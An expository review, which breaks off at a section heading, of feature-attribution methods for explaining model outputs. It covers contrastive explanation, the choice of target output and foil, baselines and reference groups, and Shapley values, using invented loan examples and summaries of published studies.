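# Feature-attribution explanations of model outputs and the selectivity of explanation

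## What a feature attribution is and what people expect of an explanation

A feature-attribution method takes one output of a predictive model and gives each part of the input, called a feature, a number for how much it contributed to that output. In a table of loan data a feature is a column, in a photograph it may be a region of pixels, and in a text it is usually a word. The methods exist because models that learn from data tend to be black boxes. Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that their workings are opaque even to the people who built them. A list of numbers is one answer to the question "why did the model give this output?", but it may not be the answer people want. Philosophers and psychologists had been studying what people want from explanations long before anyone needed to explain a neural network.

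A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a simple model and lends to anyone who reaches 600. The average applicant scores 640. One applicant scores 575, so the lender refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, the lender could hand over this table.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (thousands) | 38 | 45 | +1 | −7 |
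| Debt (thousands) | 14 | 10 | −2 | −8 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 5 | +3 | +3 |
| Missed payments, past two years | 3 | 0.6 | −25 | −60 |
| Age of oldest account (years) | 15 | 9 | +2 | +12 |
| Loan applications, past six months | 2 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | | | | −65 |

Or the lender could reply in a sentence: "You missed three payments; with none, you would have scored 650 and got the loan."

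Both answers are correct. The table covers every feature, including two that counted in the applicant's favour. The sentence gives one reason and compares the outcome with one alternative, the loan being granted. It leaves out that the same applicant would have reached 600 with a debt of 1,500 instead of 14,000. Somebody chose to mention the missed payments and not the debt. One ground for that choice is that the payments have the largest number in the table, but an applicant who cannot undo a missed payment might have preferred to hear about the debt.

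### The notation and the additive form

Let f be the model and x = (x₁, x₂, …) an input with d features. The target output f(x) is the single number to be explained, here the credit score of 575. A model that sorts images into classes or picks the next word of a text has many outputs at once, so the target is usually the logit of one class or word, its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The attribution is a vector φ with one signed number φᵢ for each feature.

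Each contribution is measured relative to a baseline, written x′, which in the table is the average applicant. The six contributions add up to −65, the change from the average score of 640 to 575. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, call this property completeness: Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

For the invented lender the arithmetic is easy, because the model is linear. Each feature has a fixed weight wᵢ, and if the features vary independently of one another, the contribution is the weight times the distance from the average, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Three missed payments against an average of 0.6, at −25 points each, make −60. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this formula as the simplest case of a general scheme. They noticed that six existing attribution methods, which looked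 quite different, all replace the complicated model with a simple one of the same shape:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Each zᵢ is 1 when feature i counts as present, with the value it has in x, and 0 when the feature counts as absent. The constant φ₀ is the output when every feature is absent. Lundberg and Lee call g the explanation model.

The additive form assumes that switching a feature on always adds the same amount, regardless of which other features are on. This is true of linear models but not of most models in use. The smallest counterexample, which Sarpong and Commey use throughout their survey, is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. Two standard methods give the features scores of ½ each, which correctly add up to 1. But g then returns ½ for one feature alone, where the model returns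 0. Each ½ is a fair share of an output that the features only produce jointly, so it is wrong to read it as the effect of one feature acting alone.

The attributions described so far are local explanations, meaning that each explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. In the loan example, the weight of −25 per missed payment is a global fact, while the contribution of −60 applies only to this applicant. An applicant who earns exactly 45,000 gets a contribution of zero for income, even though income affects the model's predictions. Models without fixed weights need a separate procedure to measure global importance. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes one called permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data among all the applicants and measures how much worse the predictions become.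 This can show which columns the model's accuracy depends on, but not why the lender refused a particular applicant.

### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) gives the standard account of what people expect of an explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know about.

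When people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than some other event Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who built on David Lewis's work in arguing that the answer must be a causal difference between the two. Miller's example is a program that labels pictures of arthropods. It labels one picture a beetle rather than a spider because the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. The number of legs can't explain why it chose beetle rather than fly, since flies also have six. The answer there is that the animal has two eyes, while a fly has five in Miller's simplified table. The picture and the label are the same in both cases, so an attribution computed once for the "beetle" score would give both questioners the same list.

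People also select among causes when they explain something. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew out the causal chain in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events and 30 causes, but people asked to explain such an accident mention only a handful. How certain a cause is does not determine whether they mention it. Faulty seals are a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch, even though the oxygen was a known cause and the seals only a likely one. Experiments on this habit, called causal selection, have found that people favour abnormal and intentional causes, among others.

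Miller's third finding is that people are satisfied by explanations that cite causes, but mostly not by ones that cite probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be content to hear that most students got about 50%, because she wants to know what went wrong in her own paper.

Finally, people fit the explanation to the listener. In one experiment that Miller reviews, participants read a police report about a young man called George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone who already knew about either George or the fight. They talked about whichever one the listener didn't know about. This fits the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which include saying as much as the listener needs and keeping to what is relevant. Breaking these rules can mislead listeners. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked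 people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied, either 3 or 31 a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student pulled both predictions towards the middle, apparently because people assumed that anything they were told must matter. The effect vanished when the experimenters said that they had picked the facts at random. In a loan table, rows worth +3 and −5 may well weaken the effect of a row worth −60 on readers in the same way, though these experiments did not use attributions.

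That last caveat applies to much of Miller's evidence, which comes largely from people explaining accidents, exams and each other's conduct. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested a case closer to ours, using software agents that choose actions from explicit goals and beliefs. The study used responses from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in six situations and compared a full explanation of each action with a shorter contrastive one. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, the full one in two, and neither clearly in the other two. However, people given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people given full ones. Winikoff suspects that one of the failures came from a badly chosen foil. The explanation told people why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake,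 but they may never have expected it to toss the pancake. So people do seem to prefer contrastive explanations in some situations, but a contrast with something they were not wondering about can be worse than no contrast.

### Finding causes is only part of explaining

Social scientists already used the word "attribution" to mean identifying an event's causes, which they regard as one part of explaining it. Someone still has to choose among the causes and convey the choice to a person. Miller applies this distinction to AI research, arguing that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is causal attribution but not necessarily an explanation. By that standard, the lender's table only provides material for an explanation.

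A feature attribution may not even be a list of causes. Sarpong and Commey point out that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference inputs, and that these associations are causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and treats such scores as, at best, hints for forming hypotheses. In the loan example, the −60 describes the lender's arithmetic exactly, but it is not evidence that missed payments cause people to default. The other rows also don't predict what would happen if the applicant cleared the debt by closing the oldest account, since that would change two features at once.

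Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that machine learning has borrowed the word "explanation" from law, philosophy and the social sciences, where its meaning is fairly settled, and given it another sense. In machine learning it mostly refers to a simplified approximation, such as g above, of a complicated function. This most closely resembles a scientific model. Newton's physics is also an approximation, and it serves engineers well because they know that it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Someone refused a loan has no comparable knowledge of where g breaks down. Mittelstadt and colleagues think experts can use such models as a kit for building their own explanations, by asking what the output would be if the data were different, but they consider the kit's usefulness to everyone else highly questionable.

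The comparison with science can also be used to defend simplified explanations. In reply to a related objection, Fleisher argues that scientists gain real understanding from idealized models, which are false in known ways, so a simplified account of an AI model can be worth having even if it does not match the model perfectly. *SIDEs* (2024) examines whether current methods live up to that defence. It concludes that leading feature-importance methods do not yet idealize successfully, and it proposes remedies. A simplified explanation is at fault when the reader cannot tell what it leaves out. Simplification alone cannot be the fault, because the lender's one-sentence answer simplifies far more than the table does.

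### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can suit its listener and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached the prediction. This may be the worst case, since the judge has every reason to rely on the explanation.

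An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but no highlight would reflect anything the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, meaning help with the user's goal, as a third quality to measure separately. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they need the explanation to learn how the model works.

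The additive form limits how faithful a feature attribution can be. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a map of scores over the input can be faithful only if the parts contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. They conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and call for judging faithfulness by degree. Plausibility is a doubtful goal because it measures how well an explanation convinces people of the model's output, whether or not the output is correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing it an ethical issue for that reason.

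### When the full list is the right answer

Some people who ask why do want the whole table. The textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* otherwise follows Miller and recommends giving one to three reasons, but it makes an exception for developers who are debugging a model and for organisations with a legal duty to state every factor. Developers are often looking for a feature that affects the output but should not, and a short list of natural-sounding reasons can easily leave it out. Auditors also have to worry about who selects the reasons. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that this person can mislead, for instance by citing a postcode that stands in for a legally protected trait.

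Experimental evidence also supports completeness. In a study that Miller reviews, Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the recommender worked, though they required more effort, and completeness mattered more than correctness. The researchers advised being sound, being complete and not overwhelming the reader, but the last aim conflicts with the other two. People trying to learn how a system works seem to have different needs from people who want to know why one thing happened.

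### The choices a practitioner has to make

Sarpong and Commey maintain that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Anyone who produces an attribution for a person to read therefore makes a series of choices, knowingly or by accepting a software default, and each one constrains those after it:

1. Which output to explain, and against which alternative. "Why a refusal rather than a loan?" and "why a refusal rather than a smaller loan?" may need different target outputs.
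2. What to compare each feature's value with. The average applicant is one baseline and a typical successful applicant is another. The model needs a value in every column, so the practitioner must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent.
3. How to compute the scores: from gradients and other signals inside the model, or by removing features and running the model again. With a language model, this includes deciding whether a feature is a word, a sentence or a whole document in the prompt.
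4. How many reasons to pass on, and whether to pick them by size, by how unusual they are or by whether the reader can do anything about them.
5. How to test that the scores are true to the model.
6. How to test that they help the person who reads them, which requires knowing what that person was trying to do.

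## Choosing the output to explain and the alternative it is compared with

An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan may be comparing the refusal with the loan they applied for, with a smaller loan, or with the loan a neighbour got last week. Each comparison calls for a different answer, so before computing any scores, a practitioner has to know which one the applicant has in mind. The practitioner also has to know what counts as answering a contrastive question ("why this rather than that?"). David Lewis and Peter Lipton disagreed about this, and the same disagreement arises in how attribution scores are calculated.

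### Lewis and Lipton on what a contrast requires

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The whole history is always too long to tell, and adding "rather than Q" to the question "why P?" indicates which part the asker wants. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His rule is therefore to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened.

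In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects that this rule is too permissive. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation still satisfies the rule, because it caused the visit to Monash and would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Yet it no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The same problem arises when fact and foil could both have occurred. Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. If both men had syphilis, Smith's infection cannot explain why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis. But Smith's infection would never have caused paresis in Jones, so it satisfies Lewis's rule.

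The rule could be changed to test kinds of cause instead of individual causes. Lipton replies that it would then exclude too much. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have helped cause a trip to Oxford, so the rule would exclude the Monash invitation even if Monash was the only university that invited him.

Lipton's own proposal, the difference condition, compares actual events. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case of not-Q. The Monash invitation explains the trip only if Oxford sent none, and Smith's syphilis explains his paresis only if Jones had none. Lipton modeled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that differ in only one respect. The condition also accounts for why people explain the same event differently. A drought explains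 why India had a famine this year rather than last year, while a lack of food reserves explains why India had one and another country with the same drought did not.

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple as it stands. It gives no rule for deciding which absent event is the corresponding one. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. Some contrasts also involve only one case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and there is no second thermometer in which a corresponding event could be absent. Finally, real cases seldom differ in just one way. When some differences favour P and others favour Q, the condition does not specify which of them an explanation has to cite.

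### Another output or another input

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies a related distinction to AI. People may ask why a model gave this output rather than another for the same input, as in "Why a refusal rather than a smaller loan?" They may also ask why it gave this output here and a different output for another input, as in "Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour?" Like the question about Smith and Jones, the second question compares two real cases with two real outcomes. In a feature attribution, a foil that is another output determines the target output, and a foil that is another input is introduced through the baseline.

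Explaining an output against an output foil is like Lipton's thermometer case. There is only one input, so every feature is present for both the fact and the foil, but a feature can support one output more strongly than the other. The practitioner therefore needs something like Lewis's test, which is whether the feature would have counted just as much towards Q. Lewis could only guess the answer for a trip he never took, but a classifier computes a logit for every class, including those it did not predict, so the practitioner can calculate it.

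### Subtracting one logit from another

The usual target for a contrastive question is the logit difference f_P − f_Q, which is positive when the model prefers P to Q. Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the attribution for a difference of two outputs is the difference of their attributions:

φ(f_P − f_Q) = φ(f_P) − φ(f_Q)

Methods based on slopes have this property because the slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes. Methods that remove a feature and record the change in the output have it because changes subtract in the same way. The Shapley value has it because it is an average of such changes. The property requires the same baseline for both outputs. One attribution per class is then enough to answer the question for every pair of classes.

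An image classifier might have two features, a for fur and b for a floppy ear, with a baseline of zero. Its logit for "dog" is 3a + 2b and its logit for "cat" is 3a. The input picture shows both features, so a = b = 1.

| Target output | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dog minus cat | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the question is "why dog?", the practitioner would rank a above b, by 3 to 2. If it is "why dog rather than cat?", the practitioner would attribute nothing to a and everything to b. Both answers are correct for the same model and picture. Fur counts equally toward dog and cat, just as Lewis's liking for good company would have drawn him to either university.

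The rule does not hold for methods that discard the sign of a score, such as the gradient norm, which measures how sharply an output changes with a feature, regardless of direction. If the cat logit were −3a, feature a would get a norm of 3 for each class, and subtracting the norms would leave 0. But the dog-minus-cat logit would be 6a + 2b, in which a is the more important feature. For such methods, one has to subtract the logits before computing the norm.

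Subtraction also reproduces the fault that Lipton found in Lewis's account. Suppose a model predicts Lewis's travels. Each university's logit gets 2 points for an invitation from that university and 1 point for his liking for good friends, and Monash gets 1 more because only its dates suit him. Both universities have invited him. The logit difference correctly gives the friends 0, and it gives the Monash invitation +2, the Oxford invitation −2 and the dates +1. Someone who reports the largest positive score will say that he went because Monash invited him, which is the answer Lipton rejected. By Lipton's condition, the dates made the difference, because each university's invitation is matched by the other's. But subtraction scores the two invitations as unrelated features, so a person has to notice that they correspond.

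### Why a probability is a different target

Many programs report a probability instead of a logit. An explanation of one probability involves every class, because a classifier computes it from all the logits, p_P = exp(f_P) / Σₖ exp(f_k). In the example, with only dogs and cats, the probability of "dog" is 0.88, and removing a leaves it at 0.88. If we add a third class, "truck", whose logit is always 2, the dog and cat logits don't change. But fur becomes important again because trucks have none, and removing a now lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.84 to 0.47.

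The slope of the log-probability shows what is going on:

∇ log p_P = Σₖ pₖ (∇f_P − ∇f_k)

This is an average of the contrasts between P and every class, weighted by the model's probability for each class. Explaining the log-probability therefore means explaining why the model favoured P over the other classes to which it gave high probability, a contrast that people seldom have in mind. By comparison, the log of the ratio p_P/p_Q is exactly f_P − f_Q, which doesn't involve the other classes.

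Subtracting probabilities does not solve the problem. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate English speech and must often choose between masculine and feminine words for the speaker, such as Italian *curioso* and *curiosa* for "curious". The researchers masked parts of the recording and measured how the probabilities of the two words changed. When the model strongly favours one word, the other's probability barely changes, so the difference between the two changes is almost the same as the change in the favoured word alone. For translation into French, maps based on this difference had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive maps.

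Conti and colleagues got better results with a relative score from *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). The score is the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil, p_P/(p_P + p_Q), which for two classes of one model depends only on the logit difference. With this score, the correlation with the ordinary maps fell to 0.33. The new maps also passed a test of whether they had found the evidence for gender in particular, in which Conti and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of the recording and checked whether the model still produced either form of the word. With the relative score, it did so in over 30% of cases after they had deleted 20% of the input, whereas with the probability difference it did so in fewer than 20% of cases after they had deleted just 2%.

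Deleting the top 5% by the relative score turned more than 70% of the surviving feminine forms into masculine ones. The rate of change from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. The researchers suspect that the model uses the masculine by default. If so, it may choose the masculine over the feminine because nothing in the recording favoured the feminine, and a map of the recording cannot easily show that.

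Chance also limits what can be explained, because chatbots often pick each word at random in proportion to its probability. Lewis argued that nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, because nothing in the causal history distinguishes the two. A logit difference can explain why one word was more likely than another, but if the model then drew the less likely word, nothing explains why it drew that word rather than the other.

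### How much the foil changes the answer

Jacovi and colleagues derived the logit difference from the geometry of a classifier's last layer, which typically multiplies an internal vector h by one weight vector w per class, so f_P − f_Q = (w_P − w_Q)·h. Any part of h at right angles to w_P − w_Q adds the same amount to both logits. They deleted a feature or concept, then removed those parts of h by projecting it onto w_P − w_Q, and measured how far the fact's share of the probability had fallen.

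Their first classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These models are known to rely on shortcuts, such as predicting that a sentence follows when it reuses the other sentence's words. Deleting the information about shared words lowered the share of "follows" by 0.433 relative to "neither" but by only 0.006 relative to "contradicts". Negation words were evidence for "contradicts" mainly against "follows" (0.195) and much less against "neither" (0.051). A single attribution for the predicted class would not show that a feature's effect depends on the alternative.

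The second classifier predicted which of 27 professions a person had from a short biography. When it predicted "paralegal", hiding names and pronouns shifted the choice between "paralegal" and "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, and the choice between "paralegal" and "composer" by 0.02 points. About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, while 62% of the attorneys were men. The model used gender to distinguish two professions whose biographies are otherwise similar. For someone checking a model for bias, this finding is more precise than a moderate score for the word "she".

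In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) found the dog-and-cat pattern in a real image classifier. As features, they used visual patterns extracted automatically from the network's second-to-last layer. For "beagle" rather than "English foxhound", a pair the model often confuses, several patterns raised both logits, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled out. One pattern that ranked high for "beagle" overall mattered much less to the choice between the two breeds, and another favoured the foxhound. Visser and colleagues show each pattern's effect on the two logits separately as well as on the difference. This is a useful practice to adopt because a difference near zero may mean that a feature affects neither class or that it affects both a great deal. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the two patterns that ranked highest for the contrast moved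 the logit difference more than removing random patterns did. The contrastive ranking's advantage over an ordinary ranking was clearest for patterns that favoured the foil.

The foil does not always matter this much. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) computed attributions with and without a foil for nine language models. On biographies from five medical professions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.93 for versions of RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. For film reviews that were either positive or negative, it was over 0.99. The researchers think this is because, with two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. Subtracting the threshold of 600 from the lender's score also leaves every feature's contribution unchanged. Contrastive and ordinary attributions were more alike when the model was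 more certain. Biographies of dentists and psychologists have little vocabulary in common, and Eberle and colleagues allow that hundreds of closely related labels could give different results, as the case of paralegals and attorneys suggests.

### Whether people explain by contrast

Eberle and colleagues also tested the claim about people. They gave annotators 100 of the biographies and asked some to mark the words that showed why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others to mark the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The first group marked eight words on average and the second four. In one surgeon's biography, only the first group marked "medical degree". However, annotators agreed with each other about as well across the two groups as within them, and the models' attributions, with or without a foil, matched both groups equally well. Eberle and colleagues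 conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

The experiment seems to support a narrower claim. Naming a foil halved the length of the answer, a large gain in selectivity, but people would have marked most of the remaining words anyway. The annotators who were given no foil knew the label and may well have had another profession in mind as a foil. The comparison with the models could not measure brevity, because the researchers cut each model's list to the number of words that people had marked.

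There is more reason to specify a foil when a model writes text, because it chooses each token from tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but does not favour any particular one. The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

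Yin and Neubig then took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They checked whether the attribution pointed to the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers". In both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive attributions did better overall, while ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. The advantage mostly grew with the distance between that word and the one that differs. This shows that contrastive attributions better match what a linguist would expect, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a model can get the grammar right using some other cue.

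They also ran a user study in which ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 preferred. Over 4,000 trials, they were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Attributions that multiply each word's gradient by its input value raised this to 64.0% without a foil and 65.6% with one. For attributions that erase one word at a time, the figures were 63.1% and 64.6%. The benefit of the foil was statistically significant but only about 1.5 percentage points. In the half of the trials where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, no explanation method raised accuracy above 52.3%, barely better than guessing. The foil changed the students' opinions more than their accuracy, at least for erasure, where they called the explanation useful 46.5% of the time without a foil and 64.9% with one.

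Later work has moved from prepared sentences to mistakes that models make in ordinary tests. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why small open models of the Qwen3 family preferred a wrong token to a right one. In one case, the smallest model wrote a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, whereas it clearly had in a larger model. For most of the failures analysed in following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent, an attribution map of the prompt was enough to show the researchers what had gone wrong. Many errors in mathematics stayed unexplained. When a model writes "0" instead of "1" in the middle of a calculation, no word of the prompt stands out, probably because the cause lies in how the model computed the digit.

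### Finding the foil that the asker left out

The researchers supplied the foil in all these experiments, but people who ask "why?" usually leave it out. Hilton (1991) holds in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question still contains an implicit "rather than". For example, the answer to "Why did the United States drop the atom bomb on Japan?" depends on the alternative. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer given by the decision's defenders is the number of people an island-by-island campaign would have killed. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer is that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. The fact that the country was at war answers neither question, because it is also true of both alternatives.

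Hilton finds that people tend to compare an event with the normal case when nothing else indicates the foil. For example, they blame a train crash on a bent rail rather than the train's speed or load if trains normally run safely at that speed and load. Other researchers whose work he reviews assume different foils, such as another choice a person could have made or what the person ought to have done. The wording of a question can also change the foil. People asked why they chose to study chemistry tend to talk about chemistry, but they do so much less when asked why they *in particular* chose it.

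Applied to the loan, these possibilities lead to quite different calculations.

| What the applicant may mean by "Why did you refuse me?" | What the practitioner needs |
|---|---|
| Rather than giving me the loan | The score, measured against the threshold of 600 |
| Rather than offering me a smaller loan | The difference between two outputs, if the model scores both products |
| When most people get one | The score, with a typical successful applicant as the baseline |
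| When the rules say you should have lent to me | The rules, since no output of the model represents what the lender ought to do |

The last row shows that some foils lie outside the model. No choice of target output will satisfy an applicant who is asking for a justification.

Where the foil is an output, practitioners commonly use the runner-up, the class or word with the second-highest logit. This is the model's closest alternative, but the asker may never have considered it. When the model makes a mistake, the correct answer is a more natural foil, and Jacovi and colleagues use it to examine their classifier's errors. This foil can still be hard to identify in generated text, because an answer may go wrong at any of several tokens and there may be many ways to correct it. Tan and colleagues had four language models locate the first wrong token and had people check the result. They accepted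 a replacement only if it corrected the answer and the model had given the wrong token a clearly higher score. This left usable pairs for 41% of the failures in mathematics and 17% to 21% in the other three tests. Their findings about attribution therefore apply to a minority of failures, those that depend on a single token.

Sometimes the exact foil matters little. Yin and Neubig compared frequent words with thousands of foils each and grouped the foils that produced similar attributions. With "he" as the fact, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine words, so a single explanation could serve for all of them. Where plausible foils give different attributions, guessing one risks answering the wrong question, as Winikoff's pancake robot may have done. It is safest to ask the person which foil they meant. If that is impossible, computing two or three contrasts takes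 little computation with a linear method, and each explanation should state its foil in words ("rather than a smaller loan").

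## Choosing what a feature's value is compared with

When an applicant asks "why me, when most people get a loan?", the foil is a group of other applicants, and the practitioner uses that group as the baseline. An income of 40,000 contributes to a score only by differing from some other income, so the choice of baseline is also a choice of foil, even when the practitioner just accepts the software's default.

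Suppose a second hypothetical lender grants a loan to anyone who scores at least 300 on this formula:

score = 300 + 4 × income (thousands) − 3 × debt (% of income) − 40 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

A lender can compare an applicant who scores 240 with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those it barely approved.

| Feature | This applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Just approved | Contribution |
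|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 48 | −32 | 36 | +16 |
| Debt (% of income) | 50 | 30 | −60 | 48 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −40 | 0 | −80 |
| Years at address | 5 | 10 | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Score | 240 | 382 | −142 | 310 | −70 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, debt is the main reason for the low score. When the comparison is with people who only just got a loan, missed payments are the main reason, debt barely counts, and income counts in the applicant's favour. The model and the applicant are the same in both comparisons, but a debt of 50% is high for applicants in general and ordinary among those who just reached 300. The zero for years at address fits Lipton's difference condition because the applicant matches the just-approved group on this feature, so it cannot explain why they got loans and the applicant did not.

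Both columns are correct, and US credit rules let a lender take its stated reasons from either comparison. Fixing either problem alone would have been enough. The applicant would have scored exactly 300 with an average debt, or 320 with no missed payments. But a lender that reports only the largest negative number will mention just one of the two problems.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can change an attribution fundamentally. The all-zeros input, which Sarpong and Commey list as a common choice, implies a particular foil. For this lender it describes a person with no income and no debt who moved house today, and it gives income +160 and debt −150. Few applicants would wonder why they were treated differently from such a person. Some fields do have a natural foil.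 *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero, presumably because physicists want to know what sets an event apart from the background.

### Reference groups and norm theory

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose the baseline deliberately. They draw on norm theory from psychology (Kahneman and Miller, 1986), according to which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with outcomes they consider normal, and what counts as normal depends on the context. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly would compare that essay with those that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

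Merrick and Taly's procedure starts with a contrastive question that picks out a reference group. The practitioner then compares the explained input with one member of the group at a time, computing Shapley values for each comparison. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature switches from the reference's value to the explained input's value, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be switched. The practitioner then summarises the results, usually by averaging them. Merrick and Taly prove that this average equals the Shapley value computed against the whole group. Several existing methods therefore differ only in the reference group they assume.

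They tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the lending site Lending Club will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, high enough for a refusal.

| Feature | Against all applications (average risk 0.14) | Against accepted applications (average risk 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
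| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Merrick and Taly stress that three features looked irrelevant until they asked the contrastive question. That matters to someone who wants every reason for the refusal, but the two largest reasons stayed the same, so an applicant who heard only those would have got the same explanation with either comparison group. The example of the invented lender shows that the main reason can change with the comparison group, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

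Averaging over a group can also hide a feature's importance. A model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. predicted 210 rentals for nine o'clock one evening in May. The time of day contributed only 3 rentals when averaged over comparisons with all the other hours in the data, yet it had the largest contribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. When Merrick and Taly grouped similar comparisons, the time of day contributed +140 against a group of hours that averaged 28 rentals and −247 against a group that averaged 375. Nine in the evening is busier than the middle of the night but quieter than rush hour, so the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out in the average.

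A reference group can be irrelevant as well as too broad. One method that Merrick and Taly examined draws each reference value evenly from the feature's whole range. For a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, the method attributed −0.79 to one person's capital gains, far larger in magnitude than its attribution to any other feature. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but the method compared them with an imaginary group in which nearly everyone had some.

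Even with a suitable group, the sample has to be large enough. In the bike example, the 95% confidence interval for the time of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals with 100 randomly chosen references, and from 0 to about 5 with the full test set. A widely used program nevertheless warns users who supply more than 100 references, because each one adds computing time. Some programs save time by replacing the reference data with a few cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the baseline, so the result estimates a different Shapley value, not just the same one less precisely.

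### Doubts that Shapley values answer a contrastive question

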